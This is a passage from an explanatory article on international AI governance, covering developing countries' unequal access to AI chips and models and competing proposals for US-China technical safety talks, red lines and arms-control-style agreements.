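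AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Fair access was one of the most common themes. Many poorer countries worry less about a runaway superintelligence than about a few rich countries owning the technology and writing its rules.

Many countries have reason to worry about being shut out. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have given 18 allies almost unlimited access to American AI chips and capped sales to most other countries, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May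 before companies had to comply, but it showed how quickly Washington could restrict most countries' access to the chips.

Access to models was also unequal in 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model began finding unknown flaws in software, the company gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their systems. By July the scheme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, but it included none from China. Limiting access is a reasonable way to keep such a model from hackers, but a hospital in Nigeria that is outside the scheme may run the same faulty software as one in Ohio, and the flaw is just as dangerous there.

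China has used this resentment skilfully. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July, and that it hosts the new World AI Cooperation Organization. It is still uncertain whether these countries will get much more than training courses and Chinese models.

Developing countries could not prevent a deal between the United States and China, and such a deal might protect them too. A wider agreement would need their help, because some have cheap electricity and want data centres, and some could become transit points for smuggled chips. They would have better reasons to cooperate if membership brought benefits such as early warnings about software flaws, test results for the models they import, or affordable access to compute. They will also remember their disappointment with the NPT's promise of disarmament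 talks.

### Technical talks or a larger agreement

In a commentary for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States and China should set modest goals. They propose regular meetings at which government specialists compare ways of testing models and making them safer. The meetings would cover only cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. Each side would take whatever precautions it considered useful, without making concessions or promising to match the other's measures.

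MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and restrictions on open-source AI out of the talks. Nearly all of China's models are open source, so Chinese officials would see pressure to restrict such models as an attempt to hold back their industry. Experts could still discuss how to make open models safer. To avoid repeating Geneva, they also want each government to send senior officials and technical experts.

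This proposal suits areas where neither country gains by cheating. If an American laboratory finds a good way to stop a model from designing a virus, the United States loses little by telling China. Sharing hacking tests is riskier, because a good test may reveal how to carry out an attack. Discussions between experts might also bring the two governments closer to agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which could make restraint more attractive later.

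Other specialists want more. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would seek some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. He also favours tighter export controls and thinks they can coexist with safety talks. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations, biological risks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. Ten weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel but announced no red lines.

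Purely technical talks do not slow anybody down. A government could adopt every good practice it learned in Geneva or Shenzhen and still race, and its companies would still fear losing if they were careful. OpenAI and Anthropic held back models for weeks or months in the autumn, but neither can make a Chinese company do the same. Only an agreement with limits and a way to check compliance would change what a government gains by racing.

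Time pressure is another reason for a more ambitious approach. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and restrictions on releases only after the two sides had gradually rebuilt some trust. Negotiators began work on a nuclear test ban in 1958 and took five years to agree on a partial one, even though the Cuban missile crisis made the task more urgent. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a similar pace would be too slow.

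A larger agreement could also fail in ways that technical talks would not. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and Trump opposes global rules. A treaty with limits that nobody could check would reward cheating, and a public collapse might leave the two governments more suspicious than before. Officials could reduce that risk by keeping the technical exchange separate from negotiations over limits, so that a deadlock would not stop the experts from warning each other about accidents.
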